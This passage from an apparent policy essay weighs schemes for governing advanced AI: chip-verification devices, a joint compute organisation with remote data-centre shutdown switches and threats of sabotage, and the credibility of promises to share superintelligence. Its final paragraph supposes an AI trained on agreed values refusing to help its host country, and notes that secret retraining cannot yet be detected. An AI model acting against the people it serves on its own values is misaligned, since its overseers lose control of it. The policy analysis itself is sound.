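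The last option is to press the leaders to accept limits. Small countries have succeeded at this before. Ireland began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 against the spread of nuclear weapons, and its efforts led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later. Negele and colleagues suggest that Europe could develop devices that check what AI chips are doing, so that the United States and China could verify an agreement without trusting each other. This looks like one of the best uses of a limited budget, because both rivals would need the devices and neither would readily trust a version the other had made.

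### Multi-sovereign deterrence

Multi-sovereign deterrence combines a joint project with the threat of sabotage. Under this proposal, an international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few remote sites, develop AI there and monitor how everyone used it. Members would get computing time according to changing quotas, which could reflect their populations and needs. The model for the organisation is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries created in 1951 to put industries essential for war under a common authority.

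MAIM relies on rival governments to stop a bid for dominance. Here, the organisation and its members could each do so:

1. The organisation could cut off a country that broke the rules, first from the best models and eventually from its computing power.
2. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could shut down data centres by remote control.
3. In an extreme case, a single country could attack a site. The sites would be far from cities, to keep casualties low.

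The minority rule is a sensible compromise. Suppose each of nine members has a 2% chance of wrongly using a shutdown switch in a given year. If any member could act alone, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 17%. If three had to agree and their mistakes were independent, it would be less than 0.1%. However, any three members could also threaten a shutdown to blackmail the rest.

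Getting the countries that lead in AI to join is much harder. France, Britain and other European countries would start the organisation, then warn that they might act against anyone who developed very advanced AI outside it, including the United States. They would begin with trade restrictions and could go on to cyberattacks, sabotage and finally missiles.

American leaders would have good reason to doubt such a threat, because France would be risking nuclear war with a much stronger ally that its neighbours depend on for protection. One suggested trigger is AI that automates a substantial part of AI research outside the organisation. The proposal treats this as likely soon, so the European governments might have little time before they had to act or show that the warning was empty. The organisation may still be worth designing, in case a disaster makes the United States and China want one,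 but the threats are more likely to end Europe's alliances than to create the organisation.

### Whether anyone would believe the promise

All these schemes depend on the leader continuing to share after it no longer has to. In the race model, a promise to raise the loser's value from 20 to 70 makes joint caution stable only if the loser is more than 60% sure that the winner will keep it. A promise to share equally, which would raise the loser's value to 100, requires the loser to be more than 38% sure. A more generous promise requires less trust, but the winner is also more tempted to break it.

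Britain relied on such a promise during the Second World War. It gave the United States its early research on the atomic bomb and sent scientists to help build it. In 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died the following April, and in August 1946 an American law forbade sharing atomic secrets with any other country. The Congress that passed it knew little about the agreement. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. If a promise to share superintelligence were broken, most countries could not build their own as Britain did.

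The satellite organisation Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent. The United States held a majority of the votes under the interim terms of 1964, but accepted a limit of 40% in the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. It still needed its partners, because a satellite network is of little use unless other countries build ground stations and make calls. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats the early organisation as a promising model. Under its plan for AGI, however, the members would agree on permanent terms up to five years after AGI arrives, when the United States might no longer need its partners.

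How long a promise to share AI lasts depends on how long the leader needs its partners. Suppose sharing costs the leader 10 a year, and its partners supply it with chips and parts worth 30 a year. If AI halves the value of those supplies every year, they are worth 15 in the second year and 7.5 in the third, when the leader would be better off if it stopped sharing. A promise to share less, at a cost of only 2 a year, would last until the fifth year. Smaller promises are therefore easier to believe, but they also do less to calm an arms race.

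The cost of sharing might also fall. If superintelligence made the leader's economy ten times as large, the leader could give away a tenth of it, an amount equal to its whole economy today, and still be nine times as rich as it is now. A rich country might keep a promise to share wealth out of decency or to avoid trouble. It would find a promise to share power much harder to keep, because power is relative and the country would have less of it as others gained more. Other countries could therefore reasonably believe an offer of money while doubting an offer of security.

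Smaller states could ask for some of the security in advance. Data centres on their own soil, shutdown switches and pieces of an encrypted model would all protect them better than a signed promise, at least until the leader can do without what they hold. Forethought also proposes a safeguard that had no equivalent in 1946. The members would agree on the values that the AI is trained to have, and forbid loyalty to any single country or person. An AI that kept to those values might refuse to help its host country break the agreement. But the other members would have to be sure that the training had worked and that nobody had secretly retrained the AI, and there is not yet a reliable way to check either.
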